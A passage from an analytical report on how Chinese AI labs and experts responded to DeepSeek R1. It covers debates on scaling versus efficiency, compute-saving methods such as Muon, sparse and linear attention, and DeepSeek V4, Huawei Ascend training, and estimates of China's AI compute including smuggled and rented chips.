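*DeepSeek技术创新与通用人工智能发展趋势* (2025), by Wu Wenjun and two colleagues at Beihang University in Beijing, proposed something closer to what Li had in mind. It recommended that companies divide a system into modules by business function. A large model would handle basic tasks, smaller models would handle particular fields, and a router would send each request to the right module. Engineers could build and replace these modules separately, which they can't do with the experts in V3. But the proposal is about making AI useful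 to insurers and hospitals, and it offers no evidence that combining enough specialized models would produce a general one.

### Cheaper scaling

On 26 January 2025, six days after R1's release, Li Guangmi, the founder of the venture capital firm Shixiang, held a closed meeting about DeepSeek with dozens of researchers, investors and engineers. The participants published a summary without names. It is available in English as Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* and in a translation by ChinaTalk.

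The participants thought DeepSeek had shown that low cost and high performance could go together, and saw no conflict between this and building larger models on more hardware. They expected China to favour efficiency because of outside restrictions. They knew of no measurement that contradicted the scaling laws. The translations differ on how DeepSeek relates to those laws. In Geopolitechs' version, the company "still largely adheres" to them, while in ChinaTalk's, the participants wonder whether DeepSeek was forced onto its path or was simply following the scaling law. In both versions, they believed demand for compute remained strong.

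They gave DeepSeek's own methods part of the credit for its low costs, since many of the techniques in its papers save on hardware. But they also thought DeepSeek had benefited from following other labs. AI advances in steps, they said, and a lab that follows needs about a tenth as much compute as the lab that took the step first. The pioneer has to train many models to find out what works, while a follower knows from the start that the goal is reachable and roughly what it looks like. DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's o1 that long reasoning was worth pursuing. If this is right, R1 was cheap partly because DeepSeek was second, and a lab that wanted to take the next step could not count on the same saving. The tenfold figure was a rough judgement, and the summary contains no data to support it.

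The participants also thought research needed a minimum number of chips. A lab with 10,000 chips may do no better than one with 1,000 when it explores a new idea, but with only 100, each trial takes too long. They suggested that DeepSeek might do even better with 100,000 or 200,000 chips.

The participants were less impressed by R1's reasoning than the public was. They believed R1 was no more efficient than having a model answer a question 32 times and taking the most common answer, since it spent the extra compute on one long answer instead of many short ones. In their view, R1 made a known level of ability easier to reach but did not raise the limit of what models could do.

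The summary is limited as evidence because it doesn't show who said what or how many agreed, and investors in the room may have owned shares in companies that R1 affected. Still, the participants followed the technology closely, and they reached their view while newspapers were reporting that the era of massive compute was over.

Wu Wenjun and his colleagues wanted efficiency for a different reason. They thought enlarging models could not be a sustainable route to AGI, technically or economically. Large clusters are hard to connect, power and cool, and Wu's team cited a forecast that training would use up the internet's public text by 2028. They believed that training on ever more text was close to its limit and that progress would come from post-training and from "test-time scaling", which means using more compute on each answer. A model might write several answers and keep the best, or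 explore several lines of reasoning and drop the weak ones.

These methods shift the need for compute but don't remove it. DeepSeek improved R1-Zero's score by taking the most common of several answers, which meant the model had to generate all of them. A lab that gives up on larger models and relies on longer reasoning will still want more chips, though perhaps ones with faster memory and less raw speed.

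The Beihang paper also compared V3's training cost of about $5.57 million with roughly $100 million for GPT-4o and $190 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The comparison probably exaggerates DeepSeek's lead, because V3's figure covers only the final training run and the paper did not show that the other figures do too.

Zhang Yaqin, who had criticised language models as inefficient before R1, praised DeepSeek for turning China towards lighter models, cleverer designs and lower prices. But in *中国AI发展趋势前瞻* (2026), a newspaper article on AI trends, he said that "the scaling law has not failed" and that the field still needed compute and data as its base. In *抓住人工智能大机遇* (2025), an editorial for a science journal, he argued that scaling was moving from training to inference and then to agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. He estimated that the unit cost of inference falls to a tenth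 each year, while the compute that agents need grows tenfold. On those figures, a company that uses agents would spend as much as before.

### A fixed threshold and an unchanged ratio

An example with invented numbers shows how people could draw different conclusions about compute from the same model. Suppose that Lab A has 80 units of compute, Lab B has 10, and some useful ability, such as solving competition mathematics, takes 30 units of effective compute. At first both labs use equally efficient methods, so only A can build a model with that ability. Then B finds and publishes a method that is four times as efficient, and A copies it. Such copying is realistic, since participants in the January meeting expected closed labs to adopt DeepSeek's published efficiency gains and had heard that Meta was already trying to reproduce its work.

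| | Lab A's effective compute | Lab B's effective compute | Ratio | Can B pass the threshold of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 80 | 10 | 8 to 1 | No |
| Only B uses it | 80 | 40 | 2 to 1 | Yes |
| Both use it | 320 | 40 | 8 to 1 | Yes |

Lab B is still past the threshold even after Lab A copies the method. Reaching that level of ability once required 80 units, and 10 are now enough. This supports the people who saw R1 as proof that massive compute was unnecessary, but only for a fixed level of ability.

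Both labs now get more from each chip, so the ratio between them is eight to one again, as it was at the start, and the lab with more chips keeps its lead. If another ability takes 300 units of effective compute, A can now build it, but B is far from having enough. This supports the people who thought that R1 had made scaling more efficient.

Suppose each lab in the example also doubles its compute every year. B then reaches any given level three years after A, because it takes three doublings to make up a factor of eight. The fourfold gain brings every future level two years closer for both labs, so the gap remains three years.

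How much efficiency gains help labs with fewer chips therefore depends on the goal. If the goal is AGI in the sense of a fixed level of ability, roughly that of a person, the gains bring it within reach of these labs, and arriving second may matter little. But if the goal is to have the best model at any moment, the gains don't help them catch up, because labs with more chips can use the same gains.

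Real labs differ from this example in two ways that could help B. B is only two to one behind until A copies the method, so a lab that kept finding new methods could keep the gap at that size. A may also gain less than a factor of four from copying. ChinaTalk's translation of the January meeting includes a warning that tricks that work on 2,000 chips may fail on 10,000, where stability matters more. But A can use its extra chips to run more experiments, so it may find more new methods than B, and it doesn't have to publish them.

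None of this arithmetic touches the view that no amount of effective compute will turn a language model into AGI.

### R1 as another language model

Mu-ming Poo, the neuroscientist who had argued in 2023 for more brain-like networks, responded to R1 in an editorial, *Reflections on DeepSeek's breakthrough* (2025). He wrote that R1 made a strong case for better algorithms as "a much more attractive approach than adhering to the scaling law", but that it was "still within the framework of" large language models. He believed the demand for computing power was reaching its limit, and that researchers would then have to study how the brain computes so efficiently and how human intelligence works through a body.

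Chinese scientists often distinguish between creating something from nothing, or going "from 0 to 1", and developing an existing invention, or going "from 1 to 100". Poo put R1 in the second category. He meant this partly as praise, and told Liberation Daily that such development may have the greater impact.

Others disagreed about whether R1 was a new idea or developed an existing one. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, suggested in a 2025 profile on Huanqiu that DeepSeek met the definition of "0 to 1" innovation. Li rejected the question, arguing that AI improves by degrees, with no sharp line between intelligent and unintelligent systems. The dispute matters for AGI because someone who thinks R1 only developed an existing idea can still hold that AGI requires a new one.

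But Poo's position had become milder. He took the speed of DeepSeek's progress as a sign that AGI was about to arrive, which would make little sense if he thought language models were a dead end. His plan for embodied AGI has a language model at its centre, with several senses supplying its input and a motor system carrying out its decisions, as in a humanoid robot. He told Liberation Daily that language models and brain-inspired AI would converge within five years. He still wants AGI to have a body and a more efficient design, but he now treats the language model as part of that system rather than as a rival approach.

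Poo also had a practical interest in arguing that AI's next step depends on neuroscience, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. It was useful because China was then drafting a five-year plan for the second phase of its national brain project, which both texts mention.

The Beihang group shared some of the old objections. Wu Wenjun and his colleagues wrote that predicting the next token was still far from human abstraction and causal reasoning, and they blamed this gap for the false statements models make in real use. But they thought R1's kind of training might reduce the problem, because it rewards correct results and lets the model check its own steps. They hoped to combine neural networks with formal logic, as DeepSeek had done in an earlier system for mathematical proofs, where the program Lean checks every step.

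R1 does not seem to have changed Zhu Songchun's view at all, since he objected to the kind of system and not to its cost. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) reports that in April 2025 he called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance" and complained that public attention to large models had pushed basic research aside.

Fu also quotes Mei Hong, a computer scientist at Peking University and former president of the China Computer Federation. Mei warned that people exaggerated isolated successes in AI and generalised them without regard to context, which led to promises nobody could keep. His warning must predate R1, because the quotation comes from an item dated 11 December that appears in an article from November 2025. It still applies well to the reception of R1, since anyone who concludes from one company's success that AI no longer needs massive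 compute is making the mistake Mei described.

Fu presents this kind of scepticism about language models as the prevailing view among Chinese experts. His evidence is a survey by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which most experts had a negative attitude towards developing such models. But the survey dates from March 2023, before China had released a chatbot of its own, so it can't show what the experts thought after R1. Fu acknowledges that some of them may have changed their minds.

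### The official view

Officials began to emphasize efficiency while still supporting scale. In May 2026, Yu Xiaohui, president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, published *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main journal of theory. He described a lasting tension between expanding scale and improving efficiency. The scaling law still holds overall, he wrote, but each further investment brings a smaller gain, so efficiency has become more important. He cited DeepSeek as a company that had matched top models at low cost.

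Yu Xiaohui also said that revenue had risen even though the cost of generating a token with a mainstream model had fallen by 99% in three years, because the low price had led people to use AI for more things. After a 99% fall, total spending rises if people use more than a hundred times as many tokens. His figure implies that each year the cost fell to between a fifth and a quarter of the previous year's level. That is slower than Zhang's estimate of a tenth, though the two men may have been measuring different things. Either way, cheap models can increase a country's need for compute, the opposite of what many people concluded in January 2025.

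Government planning is consistent with that view. Yu's institute, CAICT, described computing infrastructure as entering a stage of "gigawatt-level" competition in its *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025年)* (2026). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large power station. *国外超大规模智算集群体系结构发展的10个趋势*, a paper on the design of ultra-large computing clusters abroad, notes that the State Council's work report for 2026 called for building such clusters.

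Xi Jinping has questioned some of the spending on compute for another reason. He was worried that local governments were copying each other's projects, and in July 2025 he asked officials whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, Fu reports. A country can build too many small computing centres and still lack the large ones that train leading models. Li warned in December 2024 that many small centres far apart might be unable to train a very large model together, because the chips have to exchange data within milliseconds.

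## How have Chinese labs saved computing power since R1?

Chinese labs kept looking for ways to save compute after R1, and most of them published what they found. A lab can use such savings to build the same model with less compute or to build a larger one. The technical reports of 2025 and 2026 contain enough figures to estimate which they did.

### Muon and the cost of training

The largest published saving in training comes from Muon, a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters) that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024. The standard optimiser, AdamW, calculates the change to each parameter separately, while Muon calculates the changes to a whole matrix of parameters together. At each training step, the proposed changes to a matrix usually push the model hard in a few directions and weakly in many others. Muon makes these pushes about equally strong, so the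 model also learns from the weak ones.

To do this, it repeatedly applies the rule

x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵,

where x is the strength of the push in one direction. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two. The coefficients favour speed over precision, and a third step takes the value back to 0.71. DeepSeek, which adopted Muon for its V4 models, runs eight such steps and then two with the coefficients 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which would take 0.71 to 0.97 and then to 1.00. The extra precision may not matter much, since Moonshot found that ten steps gave no better models than five.

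Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, adapted the Muon optimizer to larger models. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) noticed that Muon's advantage shrank as models grew, because some parameters became too large for 16-bit numbers. They fixed this with weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all parameters slightly at every training step. They also scaled each update to the size of its parameter matrix, so that large and small matrices learn at a similar pace. In scaling-law experiments, Muon then matched a well-tuned AdamW with about 52% of the training operations.

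Other tests gave broadly similar results. *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimiser needed 48% to 52% as many operations as AdamW to reach any given loss. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares the two on larger models, with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, based on Nvidia's Nemotron designs. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the normal batch size (the amount of text processed before each adjustment), and its lead grew with larger batches. The largest of those runs used about 5 × 10²² operations, and nobody has published a comparison at the size of a leading model.

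Moonshot's main argument for Muon is "token efficiency", which *Kimi K2* (2025) defines as the improvement in performance per training token. If Muon halves the operations, it roughly doubles token efficiency for a model of fixed size. By the corrected scaling formula, a model of Chinchilla's size would need 2.1 times as many tokens to match the gain from doubling compute and splitting the increase equally between size and data. A lab that uses Muon to reduce both needs about 28% fewer parameters and 28% fewer tokens. Doubling token efficiency doesn't double a model's ability, since doubling compute at Chinchilla's size lowers the loss by only 0.9%.

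### QK-Clip and Kimi K2

Muon caused a new problem in large-scale training, where some attention scores grew too large. In attention, the model compares a query from the current token with the key of each earlier token, and the resulting score (the logit) determines how much weight the earlier token gets. When Moonshot trained a 53-billion-parameter model with plain Muon, some scores rose above 1,000. At that level, one token can get nearly all the weight, and training may become unstable or fail.

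Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks the largest score S in each attention head after every step. If S exceeds a threshold τ, it multiplies the matrices that produce the queries and keys by

√(τ / S).

Moonshot set τ to 100. If a head's largest score reaches 400, the rule halves both matrices, which brings the score back to 100. The other heads don't change. A common alternative, which normalises every query and key, doesn't work with DeepSeek's latent attention, because the chip never writes out the full keys during inference.

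Moonshot used Muon with QK-Clip to train Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. The loss never spiked. Attention scores hit QK-Clip's limit of 100 early on, but fell to a normal range on their own after about 30% of the run. Training compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens. With 32.6 billion active parameters, K2's run took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴.

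K2 has 54% more parameters than V3 but uses 12% fewer for each token. Moonshot chose this design after small experiments that varied the total number of experts while keeping 8 active. To reach the same loss, a model with 48 times as many experts as it activates needed 13% fewer operations than one with 32 times as many, which is V3's ratio, and 41% fewer than one with 8 times as many. However, K2 needs more memory. At 8 bits each, its parameters take up 1,040 GB, compared with 671 GB for V3's. K2 also has half as many attention heads as V3. Moonshot calculated that doubling them would increase the operations for each generated token by 83% at an input length of 128,000 tokens, while lowering the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%.

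Moonshot said it wanted token efficiency because good text is in limited supply, and it also had a language model reword some of the training text. An early version of K2 scored 28.9% on a test of factual knowledge after training on ten rewordings of a set of encyclopedia articles, compared with 23.8% after training on the original text ten times. This method makes better use of scarce data but not of scarce chips, because training on a reworded token takes as many operations as training on an original one, and the rewording itself also uses computing power.

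Muon reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss, and it runs almost as fast as AdamW. When Nvidia trained K2's design on 256 of its GB300 chips, each chip performed 1,029 trillion useful operations per second with Muon, 2% fewer than the 1,051 trillion with AdamW. The main drawback is that Muon is harder to engineer, because it needs the whole matrix in one place, while AdamW lets a lab divide a matrix between chips in any way. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to luck, since the software of the time divided matrices in a way that suited Muon, and later versions dropped this method. K2's many small experts also helped, because small matrices take little compute to process.

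### Sparse attention

The computation needed for standard attention grows with the square of the text's length, which became a serious problem once agents and reasoning models began to handle hundreds of thousands of tokens.

DeepSeek's answer was sparse attention, which it introduced in V3.2-Exp in September 2025. A small added network, the indexer, gives each earlier token s a score for its relevance to the current token t:

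I(t, s) = sum over the indexer's heads of w · max(0, q · k_s).

The vectors q and k_s are short versions of a query and a key, and w is the weight of each head. The model then applies full attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. According to SGLang (2025), a project that makes software for running language models, DeepSeek added sparse attention by further training its existing V3.1-Terminus, so it didn't have to train a new model.

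DeepSeek compared V3.2-Exp with that older model, keeping their training settings aligned, and V3.2-Exp performed about as well on public benchmarks, as TechNode (2025) reported. At the same time, DeepSeek cut its prices for software developers by more than half. A price is only indirect evidence of cost, but a cut of that size suggests a large saving.

*Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the change as one from L² to L × k, where L is the length of the text and k is the number of selected tokens. This is true of the main attention. The indexer still scores every earlier token for each new one, so its work grows with the square of the length, though each comparison takes much less computation.

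### Kimi Linear

Moonshot took a different approach, close to the linear attention in SpikingBrain. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, replaced three of every four attention layers with layers that keep a summary S of fixed size. They update it as follows:

S(t) = (I − β·k·kᵀ) · Diag(α) · S(t−1) + β·k·vᵀ.

SpikingBrain's simpler version only adds new information to the summary. If a text gives an item's price as 1 and later corrects it to 5, the summary holds 6 under the label for that price. In Kimi Linear, the first bracket removes what the summary holds under label k before the last term writes the new content v. If β is 1 and nothing has faded, the summary then holds 5. The numbers α, between 0 and 1, let each part of the summary fade at its own rate. The remaining quarter of the layers use full attention to make up for the summary's weak recall.

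The team tested this design by training two models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, each with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. One model, Kimi Linear, used the new layers, and the other used full latent attention. Kimi Linear scored 51.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, compared with 47.2% for full attention. On RULER, which tests finding and using information in texts of 128,000 tokens, it scored 84.3 compared with 81.3. It did slightly worse on two of the other long-text tests. The team also tried other ratios of the two kinds of layer, and three to one gave the lowest loss.

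Kimi Linear also saved training compute. In experiments with five model sizes, it reached the same loss as full attention with 1.16 times fewer operations. The fitted curves are

- full attention: loss = 2.3092 × C^−0.0536
- Kimi Linear: loss = 2.2879 × C^−0.0527

where C is in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The second curve starts lower but falls slightly more slowly, so the advantage shrinks as C grows. The curves meet at about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a little less than K2's training. This is a weak prediction because the meeting point is about 2,000 times beyond the largest experiment, and a rounding error in either exponent would move it a long way. But it is a reason not to assume that the saving of 1.16 holds for large models. Moonshot was confident enough in the design to use it for three of every four attention layers in its much larger Kimi K3.

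### How the cost grows with the length of the input

When GLM-5.2, a 2026 model from Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), generates a token, full attention to one earlier token takes 64 × (576 + 512) = 69,632 multiplications per layer, because each of the 64 heads compares its query with 576 stored numbers and then adds 512 of them, weighted, to its output. The indexer takes 32 × 128 = 4,096 multiplications, a seventeenth as many.

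GLM-5.2 also improves on DeepSeek's design by computing an index in only 21 of its 78 layers. The other 57 reuse the selection from a nearby layer (*LongStraw*, 2026). The table shows the average work per layer for one new token, measured in units of full attention to one earlier token. The last column applies Kimi Linear's proportions to the same model. It leaves out the fixed work for Kimi Linear's summaries, which is equivalent to attending to a few dozen tokens.

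| Earlier tokens | Full attention | Sparse, index in every layer | Sparse, shared index | Three linear layers to one full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,300 | 2,100 | 1,000 |
| 128,000 | 128,000 | 9,600 | 4,100 | 32,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 61,000 | 18,000 | 250,000 |

At a million tokens, sparse attention reduces the work by a factor of 16, or 56 with a shared index. The three-to-one design reduces it by at most a factor of four, but it also removes three quarters of the key-value cache. Sparse attention has to keep the whole cache because a later token might select any earlier one. Some systems, such as the one in *XM-Sparse* (2026), therefore move the cache to cheaper memory outside the chip.

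These savings matter mostly for long texts. GLM-5.2 has about 40 billion active parameters, so it needs about 80 billion operations per token, not counting attention. Full attention would add about 43 billion operations per token when the text is 4,000 tokens long, and 10.9 trillion when it is a million tokens long.

Measured speeds have improved less than the drop in operations would suggest. Kimi Linear was no faster than full attention on inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, but it processed an input of a million tokens 2.9 times as fast. Moonshot's headline figure for generating tokens at that length is up to six times as fast, but this depends on serving many users at once, which the model's smaller cache makes possible. For a single user, it generated tokens 2.2 times as fast.

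Both methods reduce the computing power needed for long inputs and long reasoning, so a lab with few chips can offer each user more of both, though neither method makes a small model as good as a large one.

### DeepSeek V4 and memory

DeepSeek's V4 models of 2026 accept texts of up to a million tokens. V3's cache uses about 70 KB per token, so a million tokens would need 70 GB, almost all the memory of an H800. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two ways of shrinking the cache. The model alternates between them from layer to layer.

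The first, compressed sparse attention, merges the cache entries of every m tokens into one. Each merged entry is an average with weights the model learns, so it can keep more of the important tokens. An indexer then selects the most relevant merged entries, as in V3.2. The second method, heavily compressed attention, merges many more tokens into each entry but uses all the entries. If the first method merged 4 tokens at a time and the second merged 128, a million tokens would leave 250,000 entries in each layer using the first method and about 7,800 in each layer using the second. Both methods also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since these tend to matter most for the next word.

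DeepSeek also stores numbers with fewer bits. Most of the cache uses 8-bit numbers, which almost halves its size compared with 16-bit storage, and only the parts that record position stay at 16 bits. The parameters of the experts use 4 bits. DeepSeek simulated rounding to 4 bits during post-training so that the model could adjust to it. V4-Pro, the larger model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, which would fill twenty H800s at 8 bits each but fill about ten at 4 bits. On current chips, the 4-bit experts save memory but no computing time, because the chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek expects that future hardware could do this 4-bit by 8-bit multiplication a third more efficiently.

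These savings are relative to V3.2, which was already efficient. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's operations per generated token and 10% of its cache, though it has more active parameters. V4-Flash, the smaller model, needs 10% of the operations and 7% of the cache. These figures are DeepSeek's estimates from the models' designs, not measured speeds. The savings are much smaller for short texts.

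V4 reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of ability and made a larger model feasible. V4-Flash has about a third of V3.2's active parameters, yet before post-training it beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's internal tests. V4-Pro was better than V4-Flash, especially in factual knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks, but DeepSeek used far more compute on it. The table applies the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D to recent Chinese models.

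| | Active parameters (billion) | Training tokens (trillion) | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32.6 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 40 | 28.5 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Training V4-Pro took about three times as many operations as training V3. The two labs with new flagship models in 2026 thus increased their training compute while publishing methods that save it. DeepSeek plans to keep doing both. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents a model that compresses the cache further and calls this model "a new starting point for our continued scaling efforts".

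### Does GLM-5.4 match models of two to three trillion parameters?

With GLM-5.4, released on 23 November 2026, Zhipu tried to get more out of a fixed number of parameters. In a standard Transformer, each token passes through every layer once. GLM-5.4 sends each token through 28 of its layers a second time, which adds depth without adding parameters. Zhipu continued training from the GLM-5 base model, which has roughly 750 billion parameters, instead of starting from scratch, according to Faisal's *Zhipu Ships GLM-5.4, a Loop Transformer Coding Model With Vision* (2026).

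Zhipu says that GLM-5.4 matches the intelligence of a model with two to three trillion parameters, as 罗 (2026), in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*, reported from its official announcement. If this is right, GLM-5.4 needs only a third to a quarter as many parameters for the same performance. But the evidence is thin. 송 (2026), in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐*, points out that the only figures Zhipu gave were for a model with 30 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth of the size. Gains at that size may not carry over to the larger model. Zhipu had published neither benchmarks nor weights for GLM-5.4 at its release, so outsiders could not check the claim by testing the model on their own hardware.

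The claim is also about parameters, not compute. If all layers need about the same amount of compute, running 28 of 78 layers twice adds 36% to the operations for each token. The loop saves memory but uses more processing, which suits a lab whose chips have too little memory for a larger model. It probably helps reasoning more than factual knowledge, which seems to depend on the number of parameters. DeepSeek says V4-Flash has less knowledge than V4-Pro because it is smaller. On reasoning tasks, V4-Flash almost matches V4-Pro when allowed longer reasoning.

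If the claim holds, GLM-5.4 therefore reduces the need for one kind of scale, but not the need for compute. The idea isn't specific to China. Willison (2026) noted in *GLM-5.4* that the American company Thinking Machines had released a model three days earlier that runs its middle layers three times.

### How the methods spread

Chinese labs publish their methods, so they adopt each other's within months. The clearest example is multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's way of compressing the cache, which it introduced in V2 in 2024. Moonshot used it in K2 in July 2025 and kept it for the full-attention layers of Kimi Linear that autumn. In February 2026 Zhipu replaced its own attention design with it in GLM-5.

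Labs that adopted latent attention had to modify it. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that, with Muon as the optimiser, latent attention at first did worse than grouped-query attention, the older method in which heads share keys and values. The latent cache held 576 numbers per token in each layer, while the older one held 2,048. Zhipu closed the performance gap with a modified Muon, which it calls Muon Split. It also found that DeepSeek had chosen V3's number of heads to suit the H800, and that this number was wrong for other hardware. Zhipu gave GLM-5 larger heads, and a third fewer of them than its previous design would have used.

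DeepSeek, in turn, adopted Muon for V4 and cites Moonshot's work on it. It didn't need QK-Clip because its new attention design let it normalise queries and keys directly. Zhipu adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention and added the shared index.

A lab that reads a competitor's report can skip many of the experiments behind it, and none of the tables include the compute this exchange saves.

### Huawei's linked clusters

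While the methods so far all reduce the work that chips have to do, Huawei tried to get more work out of Chinese chips by linking many of them. In 2025 its best AI chip, the Ascend 910C, could perform about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, less than a third of the speed of each chip in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs with optical links so they can work almost like one machine. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated its total speed at 300,000 trillion operations per second, compared with 180,000 trillion for the 72 chips in the Nvidia system.

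According to DeepSeek's engineers, each GB per second of link bandwidth in V4 is enough to keep data transfers from slowing down 6.1 trillion operations per second, as long as the chip computes and communicates at the same time. By this rule, a 910C at full speed needs about 130 GB per second, and Huawei's links are much faster than that. Chips with weak compute but fast links, the opposite of the H800, are therefore a reasonable match for mixture-of-experts models.

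The same calculation led DeepSeek to write a new program that splits the experts into small groups, or waves. While a chip computes one wave, it receives the tokens for the next and sends back the results of the previous one. DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and Ascend chips and reports that it ran ordinary inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong programs that don't use it. V4 also drops V3's rule limiting each token to experts on at most four servers.

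### TileLang

Most AI software runs on Nvidia's CUDA platform, which doesn't work on Ascend. The software's speed depends mostly on kernels, short programs that tell a chip how to carry out operations such as attention. Engineers usually write kernels for one type of chip and have to rewrite them for another.

TileLang is a programming language for kernels. The engineer describes how to divide the data into blocks, and a compiler works out many of the details for the chip. V4's design would have required hundreds of small standard operations, and DeepSeek used TileLang to replace most of them with fewer, combined kernels. TileLang also reduced the time the main processor spends on checks before each kernel runs from tens or hundreds of microseconds to less than one.

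A language like TileLang makes it easier to move a model to Ascend, since much of the code can stay the same once the new chip has a compiler. But DeepSeek says it chose the language for its balance of programming time and speed. It also took care that TileLang kernels could give exactly the same results as its handwritten CUDA kernels. Both features benefit a company that uses Nvidia chips.

### What has Ascend trained?

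Running a finished model (inference) on Ascend is much easier than training one there, and news reports often blur the difference. The Decoder's *Chinese AI lab Zhipu releases GLM-5 under MIT license* notes that GLM-5 runs on chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, which refers to inference. DeepSeek's test of its new program on Ascend also involved inference, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek trained V4 there. Moonshot trained both K2 and its successor, *Kimi K2.5*, on Nvidia H800s.

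Huawei has trained large models on its own Ascend chips. Its engineers reported in 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 of the chips. That took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, more than V4-Pro took, so Ascend can support a very large training run. They also trained a mixture of experts with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 chips, reaching 30% of the chips' peak speed, compared with the 39% of 16-bit peak that DeepSeek had reached with V3. However, Huawei knows its chips better than any customer does and can fix faults in the hardware or system software itself.

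Other labs have had more trouble. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips and failed, even after Huawei sent a team of engineers to its offices. The attempt delayed the model, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference.

### The price in energy and engineering

Linking more chips also takes more electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated that CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts and the Nvidia system 145, which means Huawei's system uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation. At 30% of peak speed, sixteen CloudMatrix systems would take about a month to repeat V3's training, about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and would use 6.4 gigawatt-hours. Nvidia systems would use 2.8 gigawatt-hours for the same work. At ten US cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference would cost about $360,000, which is small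 beside the $5.3 million that DeepSeek assumed for renting chips. The extra energy is more of a problem for a data centre with a limited power connection than for a lab's budget.

Engineering time is harder to measure, because no lab has published how many hours its staff spent on these methods. The work also continues after a model's release. The team behind vLLM, another program for running language models, had to make DeepSeek's indexer handle reading a prompt and writing an answer separately, and had to manage caches with different layouts. V4 combines several more kinds of cache, and DeepSeek had to design a new storage system for them because the standard one is built for layers that all work the same way.

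## How short of computing power are Chinese labs now?

Even with all these savings, Chinese labs have much less compute than their American competitors. The size of the gap depends on whether one counts smuggled chips, chips rented in Malaysia or Japan, and capacity that the labs can't spare for training.

### Chips owned, smuggled and rented

The research group Epoch AI published the most recent national comparison in October 2026. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The estimate is based on customs records and production data, so it counts chips by location and includes those China makes itself.

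China's share is smaller when counted by owner. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies did. This estimate excludes smuggled chips.

To add up chips of different kinds, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from the nearly 300,000 H100e reported in indictments and press investigations and allows for undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each one probably sells.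 The range is wide because investigators may have found anything from a tenth to four fifths of the trade.

These figures nearly account for the difference between 5% and 10%. Epoch says the 300,000 equal about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic stock of about 1.2 million H100e. It also says the 660,000 are about 3% of the world's compute, which implies a world total of about 22 million. China's legal and domestic chips would therefore be about 5.5% of the total, and adding the 660,000 smuggled H100e brings its share to about 8.5%.

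ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
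| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The first three rows add up to 1.8 million H100e inside China, close to the 1.9 million implied by Epoch's figures. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk took its numbers for legal imports and Huawei chips from Epoch, and both used the same earlier study of smuggling. A reader of the article also pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s.

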